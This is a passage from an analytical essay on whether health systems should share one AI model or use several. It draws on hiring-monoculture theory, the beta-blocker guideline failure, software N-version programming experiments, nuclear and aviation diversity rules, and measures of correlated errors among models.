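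The result also depends on errors being independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible for both people and algorithms. But their main reply is that a monoculture can use all the same information. An ensemble, a single tool that combines several models' outputs, could average the firms' separate estimates and give every firm the result.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. Each candidate's true value was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate of it included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate. In polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and in ensemble monoculture, all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. Each system's score was the average true value of the people hired, on a scale from the worst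 possible choice to the best, averaged over 1,000 runs. Ensemble monoculture scored highest, polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture scored lowest. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

The ensemble does better because averaging reduces noise. With ten firms, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. Each firm in the polyculture still bases its decisions on an estimate with noise of 0.5, and the market combines the firms' information only indirectly. But the simulation assumes independent noise. If the correlation between any two firms' errors were 0.3, the noise in the average of ten would be about 0.30, and adding more firms could not bring it below 0.27. An ensemble of medical models that make similar mistakes would likewise gain less from averaging.

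Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles are practical. To reproduce the judgment of many hiring managers, a developer would have to ask each of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Firms also collect different information, such as personality tests or social media posts, and one developer may not find it worthwhile to gather it all. This is less of a problem for some medical tasks. Three chest X-ray models can all use the same image, but combining three hospitals' sepsis alarms may require data that only one of the hospitals records.

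Ensembles can't supply information that none of their members has, so they don't help with the rare groups in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that are missing from everyone's training data. If a group makes up 1 in 10,000 patients, a developer needs about 46,000 records to cut the chance of having no examples from it to 1%, and about 69,000 to cut it to 0.1%. This favours a developer with access to a whole country's records.

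### How much free choice can cost

The 2021 theorem showed that firms can each choose a shared algorithm and all end up worse off, but not how much worse. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the total benefit under the best possible arrangement divided by the total under the worst stable one, where an arrangement is stable if no firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

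The home-support programs from the earlier example can illustrate the proof. Of the patients the programs would select under the best arrangement, some may already have been taken under the actual arrangement when their program's turn comes. If those patients account for at least half of the best total, the actual arrangement has already captured that half. Otherwise, more than half of the best total lies in patients who are still available. Each program could get at least its share of that value, on average, by switching to the source it would use under the best arrangement. Since the actual arrangement is stable, no program gains by switching, so the programs together must already be getting at least half of the best total.

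This works only if each source of advice is at least as likely to put any two patients in the right order as in the wrong one, whatever the positions of the others. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that most standard models of imperfect rankings meet this condition, including the Mallows model. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². A bias that makes the wrong order up to twice as likely as the right one (δ = 0.5) raises it from 2 to 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

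Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer reassuring, and for typical cases it probably is. In the example of the two programs, the best arrangement beats the one that results from free choice by less than 1%. But a guarantee that a health system will get at least half of the possible benefit is not very reassuring by itself. The guarantee is also more about free choice than about sharing. In the example that comes closest to losing half, every firm uses the same source in both the good and bad arrangements, but in the bad one they have settled on the wrong source.

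Hedden and Raghavan's argument relies on firms being free to choose their algorithm. If a firm's rivals all use the same one, the firm can profit by looking for good people whom that algorithm overlooks, so a poor monoculture should attract competitors. But GP practices in England don't choose the triage tool in the NHS App, and a hospital may find it hard to refuse a model that comes with its records system. They also assume in their proof that no choice has a negative value. Even a weak hire is of some use to a firm, but surgery for a disease the patient doesn't have is worse than no treatment.

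### What a shared model may never learn

Earlier critics had barely mentioned the objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling. A system that always picks what looks best may never discover that something else is better. If a good option happens to do badly early on, everyone stops trying it, and no new evidence corrects the mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan modelled monoculture and polyculture with two options of unknown quality and a long series of people who each pick whichever has done better so far. In monoculture everyone sees all earlier results, while in polyculture people see only their own group's results. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is better. For instance, if one group has a 10% chance of settling permanently on the worse option, three separate groups will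 all do so only 0.1% of the time. If at least one group settles on each option, an observer who combines the groups' records will eventually learn which is better. But someone has to combine the records, and until then people in the unlucky groups keep getting the worse option.

Hedden and Raghavan think real monocultures would often avoid this problem. Large online platforms deliberately try out options that look second-best, and some users ignore recommendations. Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. But in a simulation of hiring with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate algorithms learned more and made better choices than a single ordinary algorithm. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information made the best choices and learned about as much as the separate algorithms.

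The proof applies where any number of people can choose the same option, which is truer of most treatments than of jobs. A thousand hospitals can all prescribe the same drug, and none has to try the alternative. Medicine can test alternatives deliberately through randomised trials, and a health service with a single model could do this by randomly varying the model's advice for patients whose best treatment is uncertain. Without a trial or something similar, a shared model that sends certain patients to self-care may produce very little evidence about how they would have done with a doctor.

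### Variation between doctors and regions

The medical case for uniformity starts with evidence that the care people receive can depend on where they live. In 1973, John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn divided Vermont into 13 areas according to which hospital residents used most, and compared the care people received. They expected to find places with too little care. Instead, as Bronner and Goodman (2022) recount in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, they found large differences in surgery, admissions and spending that didn't seem to reflect how ill people were. Doctors were often unsure when a procedure was worthwhile, so they followed local habits. Wennberg later compared Boston with New Haven, two cities with prestigious teaching hospitals. Boston's doctors used twice as many resources on their patients, yet death rates were virtually the same after adjustment for age, sex and race.

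Wennberg called regional variation in care unwarranted when neither patients' illnesses nor their preferences could explain it. According to Groenewoud, Koller and colleagues (2022), in *Welcome to research in health services & regions*, such variation has persisted and is common to all countries. In Britain, people call its effects a "postcode lottery". A patient who gets a needless operation because of where they live has suffered an error that a shared model might have prevented. But *What is quality in long covid care?* points out that some variation is warranted. A model that gave identical advice to a remote clinic and a city hospital could remove useful differences along with harmful ones.

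Doctors also disagree about the same patient. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as variability in judgments that ought to be identical. They distinguish it from bias, a consistent error in one direction. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, describes a biased team at a shooting range whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. An onlooker could predict roughly where the team's next shot would land.

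A standard identity in statistics shows what uniformity can and can't do about this. If error is measured by its square, the average error on a given patient is

bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose doctors overestimate a patient's risk by 3 percentage points on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 4. The average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A shared model that gives the same answer everywhere has no noise between hospitals, so if it is also 3 points too high, its squared error is only 9. It does worse than the doctors only if it is off by more than 5 points. A model can therefore be somewhat more biased than the doctors it replaces and still be more accurate for the typical patient. A consistent bias is also easier to correct once someone has measured it.

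Noise also makes second opinions useful. The Kirkus review of *Noise* describes a patient with chest pains whose hospital requires a second opinion before surgery. The second doctor disagrees with the first about how badly a blood vessel is blocked. Kahneman and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign of error, since the doctors can't both be right, but it may also save this patient from an unnecessary operation. Patients who see only one doctor are exposed to the noise without that protection, so the case for uniformity is strongest for them.

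### A guideline that spread an error

Clinical guidelines already make medicine more uniform by recommending the same treatment for the same condition across a country or continent. They reduce noise, but they can also spread a mistake. Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, are a well-documented example. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans stopped a trial early because patients who took the drugs around the time of surgery seemed far more likely to survive. The trial was the first in the *DECREASE* series, which became the main evidence for giving beta-blockers around surgery. *Quantity Over Quality* traces how American organisations then added this treatment to a list of 30 safe practices and made it an official measure of hospital quality. European guidelines also recommended it.

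The Dutch trials later proved to have serious flaws, including fabricated data. Sonia Bouri and colleagues at Imperial College London excluded them and combined the nine sound trials, which had 10,529 patients. The Hospitalist's *Don't race to conclusions* reported that starting the drugs before surgery, as the guidelines recommended, was linked to a 27% increase in deaths. Bouri's team estimated that abandoning the European guideline would prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. The guideline was still in force when an NHS summary of the analysis appeared.

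The size of the harm is less certain than that figure suggests. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a 2020 review of earlier analyses, also found more deaths and strokes after non-cardiac surgery in patients given beta-blockers. It estimated one extra death for every 214 patients treated and one heart attack prevented for every 72. But *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery* (2024) found no significant effect on deaths overall and a benefit for some patients, such as those with chronic heart failure. The studies it combined differed widely, however.

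At one extra death per 214 patients, a hospital that gave the drugs to 1,000 people a year would have about five extra deaths annually. If 25 of those patients would have died anyway, the total would often change by five from year to year by chance alone, so the hospital could follow the guideline for years without noticing the harm. The guideline and the quality measure were also not independent checks on each other, because both were based on the same trials.

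One failure, which people remember because it was so bad, doesn't show that guidelines do more harm than good. Some doctors would have read the Dutch trials and prescribed the drugs without any guideline. But the case does show that expert review can miss a shared error, and the argument for a single model depends on that model being good. A doctor can also read the reasoning behind a guideline and decide that it doesn't fit a patient, which is harder with a risk score that comes without reasons.

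### Who is able to test a model

Another argument for sharing one model is that each model needs to be checked against patients' records, and many hospitals have few people who can do this. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had tested some for bias. For testing all or most models, the shares were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Independent hospitals had lower shares, at 41% and 31%, than members of multi-hospital systems, at 76% and 62%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't measure how thorough the tests were.

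The shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models had risen since 2023, while the shares that tested any had barely changed. A 2025 study of the 2023 survey data, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run these tests, Healthcare Dive reported, as were hospitals that built their own models. Nong told McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources were buying products "off the shelf", which developers may have designed for very different patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals were also more likely to test models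 that predict risks for inpatients than models that select outpatients for follow-up. If each of these hospitals picked a different model, many of the models might get no serious test.

Small hospitals would struggle to measure a model's error rate even with more staff, because they see too few cases. Suppose a model misses 20% of sepsis cases. A hospital with 50 cases a year could easily record a miss rate anywhere from 9% to 31% by chance. A health service that pooled 5,000 cases would usually get within about a percentage point of the true figure, and could also check the model's performance in much smaller groups of patients.

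Pooled testing can't replace local testing, however. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that hospitals need evidence from the setting in which they will use a model, and gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUC of 0.63 in an outside test, far below its advertised performance. A model can also perform well on a national average but badly in a few hospitals. The best arrangement may be a central team that tests models on each hospital's records, including those of hospitals that couldn't run the tests themselves. Such a team could test three models on the same records, although each extra model would add work. The shortage of testing capacity is therefore a good reason to share testers and limit the number of models, but it doesn't show that a health system should use only one.

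### Which hiring arguments carry over to medicine

Some medical decisions do resemble hiring. An intensive care unit has a fixed number of beds, and a care-management program, which gives extra support to people at high risk, has a fixed number of places. Chang and colleagues found that more than 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used it to identify high-risk outpatients. If a program takes the 100 patients with the highest scores, a flaw in the model changes which patients get in but not how many. Hospital admissions can work similarly because, as Bronner and Goodman note, available beds tend to fill however many there are.

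Hedden and Raghavan's reply about fixed numbers therefore applies to these decisions, but it is less reassuring than in hiring. A rejected job applicant can try the next firm, where fewer applicants are competing, while a patient usually belongs to one hospital's program and can't apply to others. Peng and Garg's finding about who misses out also matters more when the person with the strongest claim is the sickest, because a hospital can fill every bed and still leave out the patients who most need one.

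The reply fails for diagnosis, where the number of patients who can be correctly diagnosed isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan say it would also fail for hiring if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, because more people would then find work when firms used different algorithms. They dismiss this case because it assumes that there would be jobs for the extra people hired. The equivalent assumption for diagnosis, that more patients can be diagnosed, is reasonable, although extra diagnoses bring extra treatment and some false alarms.

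They also consider film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. They accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people there, but expect juries to vary their choices to stay interesting. Hospitals have no similar reason to interpret the same X-ray differently.

Even in diagnosis, a shared model can still be the safer choice if it is accurate enough. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each of several models misses 2% of them, or 2,000 people. Half of those people later go to another hospital, where a different model catches 500 of the 1,000 cases, leaving 1,500 people undiagnosed. A shared model that repeated its mistakes at every visit would have to miss no more than 1.5% to do as well. That threshold would be 2% if nobody sought a second assessment and 1% if everyone did. These figures count a late diagnosis as equal to an early one. For a disease such as sepsis,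 where a delay of hours can be fatal, the model that is right more often on the first visit has a larger advantage.

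## The engineering view that independence must be designed and tested

A second model is a useful safeguard only if it is right about some of the patients the first one gets wrong. Engineers faced the same problem with pumps and valves, and later with computer programs, long before hospitals used AI. Redundancy means installing more than one unit for a job so that another can take over if one fails. It helps only against failures that the units don't share. A reactor with two identical cooling pumps can survive a worn bearing in one of them, but a flood or a flaw in their shared design may stop both. Using pumps from two manufacturers would avoid the design flaw only if the companies hadn't made the same mistake. Safety engineers therefore design for independence and then check that they have achieved it.

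The theory applies most directly to a paired deployment. In a split deployment, another hospital's model serves as a backup only if the patient goes to that hospital.

### Failures with a common cause

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for shared failures. It assumes that a fixed share b of each unit's failures has a common cause that disables the other unit too, while the remaining failures are independent. If each unit fails with probability p, both fail with probability

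bp + ((1 − b)p)².

Suppose p is 1% and b is 10%. The first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%, so both units fail about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if all failures were independent. A common cause behind a tenth of each unit's failures makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. A third unit of the same kind would hardly help, because the common cause would still disable all three 0.1% of the time.

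Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites an earlier hardware study whose data gave values between 0.07 and 0.4 for b, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The study's example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail on 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail on only about 0.5%.

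Littlewood doubts that b stays constant as components improve. Suppose better maintenance removes every independent failure from the two units in the first example. Each unit's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but all the remaining failures are shared, so b rises from 10% to 100% and the units still fail together 0.1% of the time. The same could happen with two AI vendors if each improved its model on ordinary patients but not on the patients both models misjudge.

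### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A program doesn't wear out, and a copy of it has every fault of the original, so redundancy in software requires programs that differ. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and cost held it back, but people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

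The method's expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at a university in Virginia and another in California the specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Each program had a different set of tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out common faults.

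Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million simulated cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Each case had 241 results to check, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

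Shared training at one university doesn't explain the result, because the common faults found in a first analysis all involved programs from both places. Some of these faults came from the same gap in understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

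Diversity still helped. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one case in a million, so a buyer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly 40. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

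### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and a problem too small to allow real diversity. In their own study, which used six programming languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

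Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults, and a voting system fails either way. They thought the UCLA study's 64-page specification dictated so much of the design, including the algorithms, that the programs had little room to differ.

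A replication is better evidence than either side's account of its methods. A group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also found that the programs did not fail independently. The average failure rate was 0.6% for single programs and 0.02% for groups of three, so diversity still reduced failures, as it had in the first experiment.

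The programs were small and written by students, as the critics said, and nobody repeated the experiment at that scale with professionals. But experience may offer little protection against coincident failures. A California programmer with more than ten years of professional experience made faults whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their application, and that nobody should assume it where lives are at stake.

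### Why separate programs fail together

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because most programmers find the same inputs hard.

Their argument applies equally well to models and patients. Of all the models that developers might build for a task, some share θ would fail on a particular patient, so θ measures how difficult that patient is. Two models are then drawn independently at random from this population.

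1. For a given patient, each model fails with probability θ. The choices are independent, so both fail with probability θ².
2. Over all patients, one model's failure rate is the mean of θ, and the joint failure rate is the mean of θ².
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The joint failure rate is therefore

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence would give. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every patient is equally difficult.

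Suppose 90% of patients are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 30%. A single model fails on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9% of patients. Two models that fail independently within each group both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.91% of patients. If their failures were independent across all patients, both would fail on only 3.9% × 3.9% = 0.15%, so joint failure is about six times as common as independence would predict. This is because the models tend to fail on the same hard patients. When one model fails, the chance that the patient is hard rises from 10% to 77%, and the chance that the other model also fails rises from 3.9% to 23%.

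Bommasani and colleagues' measure H would also equal six here, even though these models share no data or components. A high H is therefore weak evidence that vendors have built their products from the same parts. Jo and colleagues allowed for the same effect when they added question difficulty to their null model.

Adding more versions does not always help either. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which the average program fails on 2 of every 10,000 inputs and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes 17 if inputs vary in difficulty by a plausible amount. Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that more than half of all possible programs get wrong. If 60% of possible models misread a certain kind of scan, a single model picked at random has a 60% chance of misreading it, and a majority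 vote of three has a 65% chance. As more models are added, failure on that kind of scan becomes almost certain. An ensemble can therefore perform better on average than its members and still be worse for the patients whom most of them misjudge.

### Methods with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from one population, so that a case hard for one team was equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They asked what happens if a manager forces the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. A case then has two difficulties, one for each method, and the joint failure rate is

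(mean of θ for method A) × (mean of θ for method B) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

How often two methods fail together depends on how far their groups of hard patients overlap. In the earlier example, a model fails on 30% of hard patients and 1% of easy ones. If a second method has the same failure rates, but a completely different tenth of patients is hard for it, each method still fails on 3.9% of patients overall. In the two hard tenths, one method fails 30% of the time and the other 1%, so both fail on 0.3% of those patients. Both fail on 0.01% of the remaining 80%. The joint failure rate is therefore 0.2 × 0.3% + 0.8 × 0.01%, or about 0.07%.

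| Share of one method's hard patients who are also hard for the other | Patients on whom both models fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 0.49% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 0% | 0.07% |

In the third row, the overlap is what chance would produce, so the result is the same as for independent failures. The models in all four pairs have the same accuracy, so a buyer could not choose between the pairs by comparing accuracy.

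The bottom row is not a safe assumption, because Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Proving one would take many programs written by each method. They report a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They do think that some difference between methods is almost inevitable, which would make the fully overlapping case too pessimistic.

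Using a different method for the second model can increase shared failures if that method is less accurate. Suppose method B fails on 40% of the patients who are hard for method A, and even more often on some other group. Although B's weakest group is different from A's, an A model and a B model both fail on at least 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2% of patients, compared with 0.91% for two A models. A health service that chose its second model mainly for being different could end up with a pair that fails together more often.

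Testing can reduce diversity too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the tradeoff between the reliability of each version and the diversity among versions. If a regulator tested every medical model on the same cases, vendors would tend to correct the errors those cases expose, and the remaining errors would tend to be ones that the test set misses in every model. Regulators can still use a common test, but they have reason to add cases that vendors haven't seen.

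### What American nuclear rules require

Common-cause failure has worried designers of reactor protection systems since the 1960s. Digital controls added to the worry because one software error can disable several backup channels that run the same program. Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1993, if a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one.

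The Commission relaxed the policy in May 2023. NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) still requires applicants to analyse each common-cause failure that might affect a digital control system, in as much depth as the risk warrants. They must then show that the failure can reasonably be prevented, that its effects can be limited, or that it poses no significant risk. They can use a diverse backup for this, or other design techniques or protective measures that they have shown to be adequate. If the failure poses a significant risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the plant must have a diverse backup.

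An applicant who relies on a diverse backup has to document why a cause that disables the main system is unlikely to disable the backup too, and a different brand name would not be enough. The policy is otherwise flexible. The backup can perform a different function from the system it protects, an operator can start it by hand if there is time, and it doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment if its quality is high enough for the job.

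The rule is stricter about the main control room, which must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, diverse from it, and able to cover the critical safety functions. The staff proposal behind the policy, NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), listed five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, maintaining the coolant supply, isolating the containment building, and keeping that building intact. The Commission's final text refers to "risk-informed critical safety functions" and lets an applicant propose another approach if the plant would be as safe.

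For the systems that matter most to safety, NRC staff also would not accept the argument that good design had made a common-cause software failure improbable, because nobody had enough experience to estimate that probability with confidence. Applicants could instead assume a deliberately pessimistic probability and calculate how much the failure would add to the risk of a damaged core or a large release of radiation.

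The 2023 policy was still in force when the regulator proposed a related rule in December 2025. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would add to regulation a general requirement that safety system designs address common-cause failures, and would treat the standard's more detailed methods as guidance. A separate overhaul of nuclear regulation, which the president ordered in May 2025, could bring further changes.

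A health service that followed this model would need a diverse backup for critical functions, but not for others such as appointment reminders. It might decide that the triage tool's most critical function is recognising emergencies, and require another route to help for patients with possible heart attacks or strokes. That route could be a phone line, provided the nurse took the history afresh.

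### What aircraft makers chose

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use diverse software to guard against the same risk. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the entire working life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually take to mean a probability of one in a billion per hour. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided not to for the 777. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their redundant computers.

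Boeing's reason, according to Littlewood and colleagues, was that keeping software teams separate would have restricted their communication with the system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise appear in every version of the software. Similarly, hospitals that want vendors to build different medical AI models may keep the vendors apart, which gives each vendor less chance to learn that others have found a mistake in the definition of sepsis.

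The civil aviation guidelines in force when Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 did not require software diversity. A company could use it in place of some standard checks, but had to demonstrate the benefit it claimed. Certification did not depend on diversity, even for Airbus. By then there were no reports of a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software. That is mildly encouraging, but such accidents were so rare that we can't tell from the record how much diversity contributed.

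Tests before an aircraft enters service can't settle the question either. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an engineer needs to see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, because a system that failed once in 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of getting through them. For one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that other arguments for it are not strong enough to replace experiments.

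### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Independence is easier to test in medicine than in aviation because medical models fail often enough to measure, whereas flight controls fail too rarely for aircraft makers to run an equally informative test. In the example where each patient is equally hard for both models, a test on 10,000 patients would find about 91 double faults, compared with about 15 if failures were independent.

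But a tester has to know which answers are wrong. Littlewood and colleagues note that this typically takes a specification complete enough to judge the output for every possible demand. The students' anti-missile programs had a specification that detailed even the geometry, and a reference program to check each output against. No comparable specification defines sepsis for every patient or specifies the urgency of a vague chest pain. Developers instead use a stand-in, such as the antibiotic orders in the earlier sepsis example, and models built to match a flawed stand-in can share its flaw and still pass their tests.

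Disputed answers can also distort the measurement of overlap. Suppose two models each get a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong in 5% of patients, independently, and the expert panel that scores them is itself wrong about 3%. When the panel is wrong, it marks correct models as mistaken, usually both at once. Each model then appears to fail on 7.7% of patients, and both appear to fail together on almost 3%. This joint rate is five times what independence would predict, although the models' real errors are independent. The distortion can also hide overlap. If both models have learned the panel's mistakes, the panel will mark their shared errors as correct and the audit will miss them.

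Training data weakens the comparison further. Eckhardt and Lee derived their result for programs written independently, a condition the students nearly met. Medical products that share training data or a base model can also share failures beyond those caused by difficult patients, so the formula may understate the overlap. A clinician isn't a fully separate check on a language model either. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) warn that a model trained largely on human-written text may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

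A health system that runs two models must also decide what to do when they disagree. When the two programs in a railway control system near Gothenburg gave different results, the signals turned red and trains stopped. In the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the flap controls, and the crew could still land safely by other procedures. Triage has no equally safe default. Sending every patient the models disagree about to an emergency department would protect some of them and delay care for others.

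Amoei and colleagues nevertheless think hospitals can adopt the engineers' main habit of measuring how often checks fail together before treating them as independent. They propose that each site have clinicians and a language model judge the same cases separately, then count the cases both get wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71% of cases. But both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital can't treat them as independent checks.

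The same method would work for two models, but it needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair if its double faults exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could get experts to agree on the right answer for 20,000 patients. A national service might, but it would have to repeat much of the work, because Amoei and colleagues propose a new audit after every material change to the model.

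## Whether different models fail on different patients

If rival products fail on the same patients, a hospital that runs two of them pays twice for almost the same protection, and a health system that divides its hospitals among vendors has more products to test for little benefit. There would then be little reason not to use one well-tested model. But if rivals mostly fail on different patients, a system that standardises on one product gives up a safeguard.

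The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure overlap in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same two models.

### Four ways to measure overlap

Suppose two triage tools, A and B, each send the same 1,000 patients to self-care, a pharmacy, a GP or an emergency department. A panel of doctors has decided the right destination for every patient and, without seeing the tools' answers, rated 800 as easy and 200 as hard.

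| | Easy patients | Hard patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools right | 722 | 80 | 802 |
| Only A wrong | 38 | 40 | 78 |
| Only B wrong | 38 | 40 | 78 |
| Both wrong, same wrong answer | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Both wrong, different wrong answers | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each tool is wrong about 120 patients, or 12%.

Raw agreement is the share of patients for whom both tools give the same answer, which is 83% here (802 + 28). Tools that erred independently and picked their wrong answers at random would still agree on 78%, because both are usually right.

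The double-fault rate here is 4.2%, compared with 1.4% if errors were independent. This is probably the most useful measure for a buyer, because the same counts show that B would be right on 78 of the 120 patients A gets wrong.

"Agreement when both err" is the share of double faults on which the tools give the same wrong answer. Here it is 67% (28 of 42), compared with 33% if each tool picked at random among the three wrong destinations. If a paired deployment sent disagreements to a nurse, she would see 14 of the double faults, while the other 28 would look like confirmed answers. This measure does not show how common double faults are.

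The last measure is a correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if both tools fail exactly the same patients. If each tool has error rate e and the double-fault rate is d, the correlation is

(d − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

For A and B this gives a correlation of 0.26. Part of that comes from difficulty, since each tool errs on 5% of easy patients and 40% of hard ones. If the tools erred independently within each group, both would fail on about 34 patients, 2 of them easy (800 × 0.05²) and 32 hard (200 × 0.4²). Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software. Replacing e² with 3.4% and e(1 − e) with its average within the two groups, 0.086, adjusts for difficulty and lowers the correlation to 0.09. The 42 double faults are only 8 more than difficulty would predict.

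### Language models on exam questions

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. The other, from HuggingFace, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

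On Helm, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options accounts for 70% of mistakes and the other two for 15% each, two independent models will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores both this and differences in difficulty between questions.

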